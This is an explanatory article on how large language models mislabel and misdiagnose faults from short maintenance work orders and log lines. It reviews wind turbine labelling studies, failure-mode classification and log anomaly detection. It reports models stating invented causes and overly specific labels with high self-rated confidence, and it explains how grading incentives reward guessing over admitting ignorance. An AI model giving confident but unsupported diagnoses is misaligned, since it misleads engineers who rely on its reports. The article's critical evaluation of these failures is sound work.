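# How large language models misdiagnose from terse technical records: invented causes and overconfident labels

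## Terse technical records and the ways a diagnosis from them can go wrong

In factories, power stations and data centres, technicians fill in maintenance work orders, machines and programs emit log lines and alarms, and engineers write a few sentences after an outage. Most of these technical records are very short and written for readers who already know the equipment. Engineers now also give them to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask whether something is wrong, what kind of fault it is and what caused it. The models answer fluently even when the record doesn't contain enough information to support the answer.

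Here are three such records. The work order comes from a rice mill, while the log line and the incident summary are made up but typical.

- Work order: "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng"
- Log line: "WARN pool-7 48/50 conns in use, evicting idle"
- Incident summary: "Checkout errors 09:10–09:25, eu-2. Rolled back. Resolved."

The work order means that someone changed a bearing on the dryer elevator, which lifts grain in the parboiling section of a rice mill. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a month of such orders in which the fields for symptom, cause and action are mostly empty. One elevator had three orders that month, for a bearing, a sprocket and "general maintenance", and nothing in the data connects them as one recurring problem. Some bearing replacements are tagged "Preventive" and comparable jobs "Corrective", so the tag does not show whether a bearing failed or was due for replacement,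 though a technician who works on that elevator would know.

The log line means that a program is using 48 of its 50 database connections and is closing idle ones. That could be the start of an outage or what happens every night during the backup, and only someone familiar with the system's normal behaviour can tell which. The incident summary omits what the engineers rolled back, which services the checkout page depends on, and whether somebody had moved the database to new hardware the evening before.

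### Technical language processing

Engineers ran into this problem well before chatbots. *Technical Language Processing* (Brundage, Sexton and colleagues, December 2020) argued that researchers had designed standard text-analysis software for non-technical language, and that industry was using it on material it did not suit. The paper proposed a separate discipline, technical language processing, in which engineers and analysts work together to adapt the tools to the domain and build shared dictionaries and data sets. The reasons for failure concern vocabulary, brevity and implicit context.

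A tutorial by practitioners Lukens, Sharp and Sexton (2023), in *Technical Language Processing (TLP)*, gives good examples of problems with vocabulary, brevity and implicit context. They looked up the nearest neighbours of "instrument" in a widely used tool that had learned word meanings from Google News, and it returned woodwinds, stringed instruments and the organ. They also counted the words in 5,485 work orders for excavators and found an average of 4.8 per order. With so few words, losing one can reverse the meaning. Many text tools discard common words, including "not", before analysis, which turns "pump not working" into "pump working". Their example of implicit context is "Pmp-01 Work Request per proc 343", which a reader who has never seen procedure 343 can't understand.

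Probably less than half of this carries over to large language models. These models keep the word "not", and most would recognise "vlv" as "valve". When Lukens and her co-presenters gave ChatGPT the word "instrument" in October 2023, it returned "equipment", "apparatus" and "device", and no musical instruments. Implicit context is still a problem, and a bigger model does not solve it, because general training text does not contain procedure 343 or the fact that a particular pump always stops on Mondays.

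Local vocabulary may also still be a problem. Raj tested a language model against hand-written rules on extracting components, failure types and causes from work orders, and the model was less accurate on every field. That result deserves some caution because the 400 test orders were synthetic, Raj wrote both the rules and the program that generated the orders, and the model was gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model well behind the current leaders.

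Software logs are also hard to diagnose from. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on language models and logs. Log lines mix ordinary words with identifiers and code fragments, their format changes with software updates, and lines from many services are interleaved. The most informative events are often rare and buried in routine messages. Engineers therefore seldom diagnose from logs alone. They compare them with performance measurements, earlier incidents and the system's written procedures, none of which are available to a model that receives only the log.

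### Three tasks and four errors

"Diagnosis" covers three different jobs, and a record that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Anomaly detection means deciding whether a record, or a sequence of records, shows normal or abnormal behaviour. This requires knowing what normal behaviour looks like.

Failure mode labelling means naming how an item failed, such as "leaking", "worn" or "stuck", usually from a fixed list. Many companies take their list from ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability data.

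Root cause analysis means finding the fault that started a failure, as distinct from its symptoms. If a pump leaks because a misaligned shaft wore out its seal, "leaking" is the failure mode and the misalignment is the root cause.

A work order that reads "seal leaking" is enough to label the fault but gives no evidence of its cause. For this reason, the rules Raj built into the rice mill system take root causes only from the cause column or the technician's remarks, never from the short description. Ma and colleagues found that most research so far concerns detecting anomalies and sorting log lines into a regular structure, but that papers on root cause analysis, the task short records support least, have multiplied in the last few years. They warn that invented content in a model's root cause analysis can mislead the people responding to an incident.

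Four errors recur in diagnoses from terse technical records, and one invented record can illustrate all four. Suppose a plant stops one of its pumps every week so that the standby pump takes a turn, and the operator writes, "P-2B s/d for wkly c/o, rstd 0610, OK". This means that pump 2B was shut down for the weekly changeover and restarted at 06:10, and that nothing is wrong.

A **misreading** gets the meaning of the text wrong. The model expands "c/o" to "change-out" and reports that a technician replaced the pump.

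In a **false alarm**, the model labels a normal event as a fault. Here it might interpret "shut down" and "restarted" correctly and still report an unplanned stoppage, because in most of its training text, a pump that stops and restarts is faulty. A missed anomaly is the opposite mistake, in which the model labels a real fault as normal.

An **overconfident label** is a wrong label marked with high confidence, such as "Failure mode: spurious stop. Confidence: High." An engineer would probably check the same label if it were marked "Low", but the "High" rating discourages checking.

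An **invented cause** is a cause stated as fact without support from the available evidence. An example is "the pump tripped because a bearing overheated" when the record contains no mention of a bearing or a temperature. An invented cause can still turn out to be true by luck. A model that offers bearing trouble as one possibility to check has not invented a cause, because it has not stated it as fact.

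In practice, one error can lead to another. A model that misreads "changeover" as a replacement may infer a breakdown to explain the replacement, then invent a failed part to explain the breakdown.

In *Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification*, Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li (2023) gave phrases from real work orders to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. For "runs for a while and trip", it replied that the phrase "suggests an electrical failure", which could be due to an overload, a short circuit or some other electrical issue. When the researchers added an instruction to answer with only the failure mode, the model answered "Overheating" for the same phrase. Under the same instructions, it labelled "requires rebuild" as "Noisy operation", though nothing in the phrase indicates noise.

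The added sentence may not have caused the model to switch faults, because the team also saw answers vary between runs with identical instructions. GPT-3.5 is also very old by now, so the example doesn't show how often current models do this. The effect of the format is still relevant, though. The one-word reply, the kind a maintenance database can store, could not include the "suggests" and "could be" that hedged the longer reply.

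### Why a model answers when it does not know

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word, based on the text so far. It learned what is likely from an enormous quantity of text. After "the pump tripped because", likely continuations include an overload, a worn bearing and loss of suction. The model produces one of these without checking what happened to the pump. It chooses a diagnostic label in the same way, by writing what most naturally follows the record and the question.

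Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this leads to confident falsehoods. In their running example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The first part of their explanation is statistical. Writing valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, because a writer implicitly has to judge every candidate sentence. Kalai and colleagues proved that, apart from some correction terms that are often small, a model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in judging. For facts that follow no pattern, judging is close to random guessing unless the model has seen the fact often enough. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that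 has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

The reason pump 2B stopped on a particular morning is a fact of this kind, and it usually doesn't appear in the training text. Pumps stop for a handful of common reasons, so a guess about a pump will be right far more often than a guess about a birthday, but the wrong guesses will look no different from the right ones.

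Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher at any *p* above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure, and developers tune their models to score well. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would earn *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when the model is more likely right than wrong.

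Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible fabrication can therefore earn more reward than an admission of ignorance.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

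| Model | Reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |

These percentages are shares of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42% and comes to fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Frequent guessing also doesn't mean that a model knows less. Claude Opus 5.5, which guesses often, got 66% right at a slightly lower setting than the one in the table. The questions test recall of facts rather than the reading of work orders, so the same percentages are unlikely to hold in a maintenance office.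 Still, the range from 4% to 59% among leading models suggests that guessing is not inherent to language models and that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

### How to count the errors

Suppose a plant has 1,000 records, 20 of which describe real faults, and a model reports 30 faults, 15 of them real. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, here 15 out of 30, and false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of real faults that the model reports, here 15 out of 20, and it falls when the model misses faults. Reporting fewer faults can raise precision but lower recall, and reporting more can do the opposite. Where faults are rare, precision can be low even if the model flags very few normal records as faults.

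Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks a hundred labels as 90% certain, about ninety should be correct. Often the model only writes a word such as "High" beside its answer. It generates that word the same way it generates the label, and the only way to learn how reliable the "High" answers are is to count how many were right.

Abstention, or answering that the record does not contain enough information, can help a system avoid wrong diagnoses. On Raj's synthetic orders, the rice mill system's rules assigned a root cause in 62% of cases, and all of those causes were correct. The rules left the field open in the remaining cases, and the system can send a question to a technician when a failure keeps recurring without an explanation. A precision figure means little without the share of cases that the system answered, because a system that always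 abstained would never invent a cause but would be useless.

Abstentions also need a fixed wording. When GPT-3.5 could not classify a phrase in Stewart and colleagues' study, it returned "Insufficient information", "N/A", "None", "No failure mode detected" and several other variants, which a program cannot easily group into one category.

Their main test used 62 phrases that an expert had labelled with ISO 14224 codes. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 with the list of valid codes in its instructions, and 0.81 after further training on 502 labelled examples. Much of the gain came from one code, "Minor in-service problems", which applied to 17 of the 62 phrases and whose score rose from 0.11 to 1.00. The people who do the coding decide by convention what counts as minor. The model could hardly have worked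 out that convention from the phrases alone, but a few hundred examples seem to have been enough to teach it.

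## Labelling wind turbine maintenance notes

Stewart and colleagues could train GPT-3.5 because an expert had already coded several hundred phrases, but a wind farm operator with thousands of unlabelled notes has no such examples. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance*, cite a case in which a specialist took two working weeks to process one wind farm's records by hand. Operators calculate failure rates from the labels and use those rates to plan servicing and spare parts.

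That benchmark was the first in a series of three studies by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the wind farm operator Nadara, all using general-purpose models without further training. In the latest study, a researcher checked the labels and accepted most of them. The rejected labels included some that named a more specific fault than the note supported. The rules meant to prevent unsupported labels also discarded a good deal of usable information.

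### What fine-tuning teaches

In 2023, the solution was fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, because instructions alone had not worked well. Even when given the list of valid codes, GPT-3.5 sometimes invented others, such as "Fail to open" for "sticking shu" and "Fail to adjust" for "cant be adjusted". Adding example phrases with their codes to the instructions made almost no difference. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did worse than a much smaller text classifier, which scored 0.60 after training on the expert's examples and was light enough for a desktop computer. With fine-tuning, which cost only about a dollar per experiment, GPT-3.5 did much better than the classifier.

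The score that rose from 0.46 to 0.81 gives every phrase equal weight. Macro-F1, which gives every code equal weight, rose only from 0.53 to 0.62. The fine-tuned model scored zero on six codes, which together covered ten phrases. One of the six was "Other", on which the untrained model had scored 0.40. Only two test phrases belonged under "Other", so the drop could be chance, but it's an unfortunate code to lose because it is for phrases that fit nowhere else.

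Fine-tuning can also teach a model labelling conventions that add information not in the note. One of the expert's examples paired "triping" with "Electrical". That convention is sensible at a site where trips are nearly always electrical. But a jammed pump can also trip its motor, so at another site the same label would name a cause that the note does not support.

Conventions and vocabulary differ between companies. Walgern (2025), in *Field-data based reliability modelling of wind turbine subsystems*, trained simple text classifiers on maintenance reports from one wind operator and tested them on another operator's reports. They scored only half to two-thirds as high as classifiers trained on the second operator's own reports. Even on different wind farms run by the same operator, the classifiers got only about half the labels right. Large language models start with far more general knowledge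 and may transfer better, but a company that fine-tunes one on another company's labels should expect some loss of accuracy.

### Self-reported confidence in the 2025 benchmark

Malyi and colleagues gave eleven models just over 400 notes. Judging by the published samples, most were only a phrase or two long. One reads "Stops with the error", with the additional observation "Sludge pitch hydraulic station". The pitch system turns the blades to control how much wind they catch. For each note, the model chose a maintenance type and an issue category from lists the researchers had narrowed to the relevant component, and reported its confidence.

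Labels that OpenAI's o3 marked "High" confidence had an F1 score of 0.91, and those it marked "Low" scored 0.50. With ratings like these, an operator could accept the "High" labels and send the rest to an engineer. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that the researchers ran on a laptop, scored only 0.64 on its "High" labels and 0.63 over all its labels, so its "High" rating was almost useless for picking out accurate labels.

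These scores measure agreement with GPT-5, not correctness. The researchers used GPT-5's labels as the answer key, which is why GPT-5 has a perfect 1.00. The 0.91 means that when o3 was confident, it usually chose the same label as GPT-5, another model from the same company. If both models misread an abbreviation in the same way, the benchmark counted the mistake as a success.

The benchmark's own results give a further reason for doubt. The researchers also identified the label that most of the eleven models chose for each note. GPT-5 agreed with the majority 80% of the time, less often than every other model except the small Mistral 7B, at 76%. GPT-5 mini agreed 91% of the time. GPT-5 may have been right on difficult notes that the others got wrong, but there is no way to tell because nobody compared its answers with expert labels.

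The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Phi-4, because it and the other small models read English translations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the larger models read the original Portuguese. The researchers selected the most informative notes, so the results probably overstate how well all eleven models perform. The models are all old now, but the gap between o3 and Phi-4 is still a good reason to test a model's confidence ratings on local notes before relying on them.

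Using one model's output as the reference for another is a common shortcut. In *LogSyn*, Agarwal, Chatterjee and Chatterjee (2025) had Gemini label 6,169 aircraft maintenance records and corrected by hand the labels they thought were wrong. They measured their own system, which ran on GPT-4 or Gemini, against the corrected set, and had a second language model grade its summaries.

### Experts disagree as well

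Malyi and colleagues did not treat expert labels as the truth, since experts often disagree. The evidence for this disagreement comes from Walgern, Beckh and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of using text classifiers for standardising maintenance data of wind turbines*, and Walgern's thesis gives the details. Two organisations independently labelled the same maintenance reports using RDS-PP, a coding system that gives each part of a power plant a code. The researchers then calculated failure rates from each set of labels.

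The second organisation's labels gave a failure rate 3.5 times the first's for the fire extinguishing system, but only 0.71 times the first's for the generator switching system. Both 2025 Edinburgh papers describe the difference as "over 300%", which is slightly wrong because 3.5 times as high is 250% higher, and only one subsystem differed that much. The drive train, which includes the gearbox and main bearing, may be more worrying, because its failure rate was 1.79 times as high in one set of labels as in the other, even though both sets covered the same turbines and reports.

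Walgern offers several explanations for why the two organisations labelled records differently. Some components fit more than one code, and the organisations still disagreed after regular discussions about such cases. The study counted a replacement as a failure only if it was corrective rather than planned, which is often unclear from a short report. The labellers' backgrounds probably mattered too. For the power converter, the second organisation assigned specific component codes at least 1.6 times as often as the first and used the general converter code less. Walgern suggests that the second organisation may have had power electronics specialists who felt able to choose a specific code where other engineers chose the general one.

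So one expert's labels are an uncertain reference. A language model's labels do not solve this, because the model can apply the same doubtful interpretation to every note. Several experts who label the notes independently and then resolve their disagreements would give a better reference, and their disagreements would show which notes are ambiguous.

### Causes inferred from a series of notes

In the benchmark, the models labelled one note at a time. In *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs*, Malyi, Shek and Biscaya (2025) instead gave GPT-5 all 92 notes from the turbine with the most frequent maintenance events, in date order, and asked which events might have caused others. GPT-5 proposed twelve causal chains, each with a confidence level.

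One chain that GPT-5 rated as high confidence concerned the generator's speed measurement. Over several months, technicians replaced a rotation monitor, then the circuit board that connects the speed sensor to the converter, and finally the sensor itself. GPT-5 inferred that the whole measurement system had been degrading, which the researchers reasonably call plausible. But the technicians would have written the same three notes if the sensor had been faulty from the beginning and they had replaced the wrong parts first. The order of the repairs fits both explanations, so the high rating seems unjustified. GPT-5 was less confident about a chain that linked grease retention in the yaw drive, which turns the turbine to face the wind, to later brake adjustments.

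GPT-5 also compared three wind farms and suggested reasons for their differences. Some were cautious. To explain frequent fire detector replacements, for example, it wrote that the detector model "may be overly sensitive to dust or humidity". Others were stated as fact, such as that the local microclimate "causes rime icing and measurement bias". The prompt had asked for hypotheses, and all the suggestions appeared under the heading "Hypothesis", so they don't count as invented causes in that form. If someone copied the microclimate claim into a maintenance report without its heading, it would read as an established finding.

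From 1,065 notes about power converters, GPT-5 identified 15 failure modes and attributed about 20% of events to a breaker known as Q8. It generated its percentages as text, without using a program to count the notes, and Malyi and colleagues describe them as estimates. When the paper came out, no domain expert had validated the chains, the hypotheses or the counts.

### The 2026 workflow

*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) combined both approaches in a system that processed 16,316 records from 280 turbines, covering just over nine years. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the run took under seven hours of processing and cost $369.

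1. Software merged each work order's description, dated notes and failure code into one text, and masked the names of sites and contractors.
2. GPT-5.4 proposed a system code, such as the one for the gearbox lubrication system, wherever the existing code was missing or looked wrong.
3. It read the records for each system in batches and drew up lists of candidate actions and failure modes. The prompt asked it to keep rare, technically specific cases, even those that occurred only once. No expert reviewed the lists before the next step.
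4. It then took each record separately and chose one of six maintenance types, such as "Corrective" or "Inspection", and an action from the list.
5. For records that still needed one, it chose a failure mode from the list for that system.

The prompt included the turbine's hardware if the operator had recorded it. Some turbines pitch their blades with electric motors and backup batteries, others with hydraulic pumps and cylinders, and a word like "drive" or "controller" in a note means different things in the two designs. With the hardware known, the model was given only the failure modes possible on that machine. This is an easy way to supply some of the context that a technician takes for granted.

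For each label, GPT-5.4 had to write one sentence linking the label to the text of the record, rate its confidence as High, Medium or Low, and state whether a person should review the answer. The workflow accepted a label only if the confidence was High and the model had not asked for review. When it rejected a system code, it kept the old code or left the field empty. It replaced a rejected maintenance type, action or failure mode with "Not enough information".

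So the model's own ratings determined which of its answers were trusted. Malyi and colleagues state that these ratings are not calibrated probabilities. A later section covers the numerical confidence scores that some log analysis systems compute.

Under the rule, the workflow accepted only 40% of the proposals for the 1,251 records without a system code, which makes sense because many of these records had little text. The rule filtered out almost no failure modes. Of the 12,088 records that reached that step, only 304 ended as "Not enough information", and the model itself had given that answer for some of them. GPT-5.4 was highly confident about nearly every failure mode it chose.

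### The check of 800 records

To check the labels, Malyi took a balanced random sample of 800 records and compared the final value of all four fields with the full text of each record. The table gives the percentage approved, overall and for groups of outcomes.

| Outcome | System code | Maintenance type | Action | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 records | 94.8% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% |
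| Changed label | 94.3% | 64.9% | – | – |
| Unchanged label | 94.6% | 99.2% | – | – |
| Specific label | – | – | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| Unresolved | 97.6% | 81.2% | 89.0% | 46.7% |
| Not applicable | – | – | – | 67.8% |

"Unresolved" means "Not enough information" or, for system codes, an empty field. A few records labelled "Other" appear only in the top row.

All four fields passed in 58.8% of the records. That is only a little more than the 55% expected if errors in the four fields were unrelated, so the mistakes are spread over many records. Anyone who needs every field to be correct would have to fix about two in five records.

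The 64.9% is the clearest evidence about self-reported confidence. All 174 changed maintenance types in the sample had passed the acceptance rule, so GPT-5.4 had reported high confidence in the new label and had not flagged it for review. Malyi rejected 61 of them. At that rate, around 1,200 of the 3,541 changes in the archive would be wrong. One of the paper's own examples shows such an error. A contractor inspected lubrication pipes for corrosion and then removed the corrosion. The model changed the type from "Corrective" to "Inspection", although its instructions defined an inspection as a check without immediate repair.

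Unchanged labels did far better, partly because the test for them was easier. A changed system code or maintenance type needed positive support in the text. An unchanged one passed unless the text clearly contradicted it, even if the note gave no clue to the purpose of the work. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to overwrite a database, but the 99.2% shouldn't be read as accuracy. Without the unchanged labels, approval for maintenance types drops from 87.3% to 67%. Changed system codes did much better, at 94.3%.

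Malyi, the first author, made all 3,200 decisions alone, so there is no measure of how much another engineer would have agreed. Walgern's results suggest that the disagreement could be large. Malyi was also judging labels that the workflow had already assigned. The paper cites experiments in which incorrect suggestions from a model impaired people's judgement, and it recommends that several experts label the notes before seeing the model's answers.

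### Labels more specific than the note

In one of the rejected records, a technician's note described an alarm and an improvement after a replacement. This was enough to conclude that a generator bearing had been defective, but the model labelled the record "rolling-contact fatigue".

In rolling-contact fatigue, repeated loading cracks the bearing's metal until flakes break off. Bearings also fail because of poor lubrication or dirt, and in generators because of stray electric current. Someone normally has to look at the damaged bearing to tell which of these happened. An alarm that stops after the bearing is replaced is consistent with any of these causes. The model therefore got the component right but added a mechanism for which it had no evidence.

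The wording probably came from the batch step. GPT-5.4 had put two such failure modes on its list for generators, one for the bearing at each end. The prompt had asked the model for separate entries where it inferred different mechanisms or causes. When it later labelled individual records, it chose from this list. If the list had no plain entry such as "bearing defect", the model had to choose between a label that was too specific and none at all. The two fatigue labels ended up on 232 records. Malyi and colleagues note that vibration and noise, the usual signs in these records, do not establish rolling-contact fatigue. Many of the 232 may therefore have the same problem.

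The workflow also described common mechanisms, possible symptoms and candidate causes for each failure mode. One work order reads "Replacement of the degraded pads of the main brake disc of the drive train." From the single word "degraded", the workflow produced the failure mode "Brake pads worn or thermally degraded" and the candidate cause "Normal service wear accelerated by repeated braking duty and temperature exposure". The note contains nothing about heat or frequent braking.

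The paper presents such descriptions as general background drawn from many records and does not claim that they apply to each one. A sparse record could still get its causes from this shared description, and in the finished data they would appear beside a particular work order. An engineer who looked up that brake would easily mistake "temperature exposure" for a technician's finding. The 800-record check covered only the failure mode titles, so nobody knows how often the causes fit the records.

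Some entries on the list were better. "Yaw motor overload alarm without confirmed hardware defect" records the symptom without adding a guessed fault. For the most common failure mode in the paper's selection, damage to the blade shell or coating, the candidate causes include damage found during inspection "with exact cause not recorded". Malyi and colleagues object that this is in the wrong field, but it is an honest statement that the cause is unknown.

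Even correct labels can produce a misleading count. The workflow assigned "Replace gearbox" to 101 work orders, which seemed too many given the operator's experience. When the researchers read them, they found 48 main accounts of a replacement and 34 further or possibly duplicate accounts. Nine orders only planned or suggested a replacement. The check's rules accepted a plan as support for an action label, so a record could pass even if no one had worked on the gearbox.

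### Labels withheld from notes that supported one

The workflow left 3,441 records, about a fifth of the archive, without a failure mode. In the sample, Malyi approved leaving the field blank in 79 of 169 such records (46.7%). The other 90 contained enough information to fill it, either with some description of the fault or with "Not Applicable" because the work didn't concern a failure. Most of the 180 rejected failure modes were wrongly missing or wrongly marked "Not Applicable", while 70 were titles that were too specific or otherwise wrong.

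GPT-5.4 never saw 3,137 of these 3,441 records at the failure mode step. To avoid unnecessary requests to the model, a fixed rule copied "Not enough information" from the action field to the failure mode field. The rule works only if a note too vague to show what the technician did is also too vague to show what was wrong, which often isn't the case. For example, "oil leak in hub, see details" describes no action but clearly reports a leak.

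The order of the rules made this worse. A second rule assigned "Not Applicable" to preventive work, since routine servicing involves no failure, but it ran after the first. So 465 preventive records with an unclear action were labelled "Not enough information", even though their maintenance type was enough to label them "Not Applicable". Checking the maintenance type first would presumably have fixed most of them with no downside. It is unclear how many of the remaining mistakes came from the copying rule and how many from the confidence requirement, because the check did not separate them.

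Malyi and colleagues read all 2,065 records for which the workflow had found no maintenance type, action or failure mode. Many really were uninformative, containing only an alarm message, a list of outstanding work, or phrases like "work completed" and "see details". Length was a poor guide to how informative a record was, since descriptions without a failure mode had a median of 20 words, about four times the average for the excavator work orders that Lukens and her co-presenters counted.

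Walgern found a similar problem with the simpler classifiers. When they could not place a report, they gave it a general code for the whole turbine, and the failure rate for that code was seven to nine times as high as with manual labels. Walgern suggested having people relabel only the reports with the general code and leaving the rest to the classifier. The same approach would suit the Edinburgh workflow, where people would read 3,441 records instead of 16,316. It would not correct the confident labels that were wrong.

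For new records, Malyi and colleagues propose using the model while the technician writes the note. It would suggest a code and prompt for missing details, such as the component, a measured value or whether the work is finished. The technician could accept the suggestion, correct it or mark a detail as unknown. The advantage is that the person who saw the part can still describe it. A later section covers Raj's related idea of a maintenance knowledge base that people have checked.

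## Normal log entries reported as faults

A technician can supply a missing detail when a model asks, but often nobody can tell it whether a log line is normal. Programs generate the lines, often thousands an hour, and the person who wrote the message may have left the company years ago. When researchers gave small models supercomputer logs without any background information, the models found nearly every real anomaly but also flagged a large share of the normal entries.

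### Judging a log line on its own

Peng, Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, tested five freely downloadable models on logs from four supercomputers: Blue Gene/L (BGL), Thunderbird, Spirit and Liberty. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which made them far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers drew 2,000 test entries from each machine's logs. In the simplest version of the test, they gave the model one raw log entry and asked whether it was normal or anomalous.

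All five models found at least 99% of the anomalies on every machine. The table covers the normal entries that Mistral 7B, the best model overall, also flagged. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Machine | Anomalous entries | Recall | Precision | Normal entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 8% | 99% | 24% | 27% |
| Thunderbird | 1.4% | 100% | 4% | 35% |
| Spirit | 67% | 100% | 83% | 41% |
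| Liberty | 38% | 100% | 49% | 64% |

Mistral's precision was highest on Spirit, mainly because two-thirds of the test entries there were anomalous. It flagged 41% of Spirit's normal entries, but only 27% of BGL's. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, shows most clearly how the share of anomalies affects precision. It flagged practically everything on all four machines, and this useless behaviour gave it a precision of 1.4% on Thunderbird and 67% on Spirit.

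Larger models would probably raise fewer false alarms, as the larger ones did here. But part of the difficulty has little to do with ability, because many normal log messages contain alarming words and the people who run a machine decide which messages matter. Peng and colleagues note that similar messages can have different severity levels on different systems, so the right label for a line on one machine may be wrong on another.

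### Adding knowledge of the system

Peng and colleagues built a system, EnrichLog, that gives the model this local knowledge without retraining it.

1. A language model condensed the documentation for each machine's logs, including the definition of an anomaly and the labelling method, into a short summary.
2. A program called a parser sorted past entries by log template, which is the fixed part of a message once changing values such as addresses and counts are removed. The system then picked representative entries for each template.
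3. GPT-5 mini received each representative entry, its correct label and the summary, and wrote a brief explanation of why the entry was normal or anomalous.
4. The system stored these explanations in a searchable database, along with a random selection of labelled past entries.
5. For each new entry, it retrieved the most similar explanations and past entries and added them to the prompt.

With this material, Mistral's precision rose from 24% to 99% on BGL and from 4% to 93% on Thunderbird. It reached more than 99% on the other two machines, and recall did not fall on any of them. Across the four test sets, false alarms fell from about 2,250 to 7.

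These figures come from a two-step version, in which the model first judged the raw entry alone and the system retrieved background only if the answer was something other than a confident "normal". Skipping retrieval for the other entries was fairly safe because the models missed so few anomalies in the first step. In a timing test, the two-step version halved Mistral's average time per entry, from 0.47 to 0.23 seconds. It made Qwen3 4B slower, because that model sent 91% of entries on to the second step.

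When the prompt contained only the documentation summary and the new entry, Mistral's precision on BGL was 22%, slightly worse than with no background, and its recall dropped to 82%. When GPT-5 mini wrote its explanations from the full documents, Mistral's precision was 87%, compared with 98% when GPT-5 mini had no documents and 99% when it had the summary. Retrieving similar past entries without explanations, as an earlier method called RAGLog does, gave 92% on BGL but only 16% on Thunderbird.

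So most of the improvement came from past labelled entries and from explanations based on those labels. The paper accurately calls the method "training-free", but an operator without labelled logs could not build it. Stewart and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3.5 depended on labelled examples in much the same way. Some of the gain may come from looking up how a person labelled an almost identical line. That is a good way to sort logs, but it will work less well when a software update changes the messages.

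A harder test used 5,181 BGL entries from templates that cover both normal and anomalous events, so matching an entry to a template doesn't show whether it is anomalous. Mistral flagged about 6% of the normal entries and missed 9% of the anomalies, for a precision of 93% and a recall of 91%. The added knowledge did not help some models. Llama 3.2 1B found none of the BGL anomalies with it, probably because it could not handle the longer prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B still had a precision of only 24% on Thunderbird.

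### When faults are rare

Most working systems have far fewer faults than these test sets. Suppose a monitoring program divides its logs into windows, which are runs of lines that the model judges together. If 100 out of 100,000 windows contain a real anomaly, a model with 95% recall finds 95 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 99,900 normal windows, it raises 1,998 false alarms. That makes 95 of its 2,093 alerts real, a precision of about 4.5%. If each window covers one minute, engineers get about 30 alerts a day, of which one or two are real.

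In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* is the share of normal windows that the detector flags and *s* is the share of windows with a real anomaly, then

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

When *s* is very small, *f* matters far more than *r*. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision to only 4.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one in 1,050 normal windows.

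The same calculation applies to EnrichLog, which Peng and colleagues also ran on the full BGL test set of more than 900,000 lines. With EnrichLog, Mistral had a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 99.7%. If 8% of those lines were anomalous, as in the smaller sample, Mistral flagged about 0.12% of the normal ones. On a system with one anomaly per thousand lines, the same error rates would produce about 117 false alarms for every 100 real alerts. That is a precision of 46%, far below the test result, though engineers could still work with it. Without the added knowledge, Mistral would raise nearly 27,000 false alarms for the same 100 anomalies.

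### Rare operations

In *LogNEO*, Eje, Sharma and colleagues (2026) read their detector's false alarms to find out which normal events caused them. The detector, also called LogNEO, works differently from a prompted chatbot. It builds on GPT-Neo, an older open model, which the researchers trained on sequences of log templates from normal operation to predict which template is likely to come next. One test set came from HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines and whose logs contain only 11 templates. On this set, LogNEO flags a sequence if any entry falls outside the five templates it ranked most likely at that point. Its precision was 88% and its recall 98.5%.

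The researchers inspected 50 of the false alarms on HDFS and attributed 62% to rare but valid operations, such as the emergency recovery of a data block. In another 28%, the parser had assigned the same template to two messages with different meanings. The remaining 10% were borderline cases whose outcome depended on randomness in the model.

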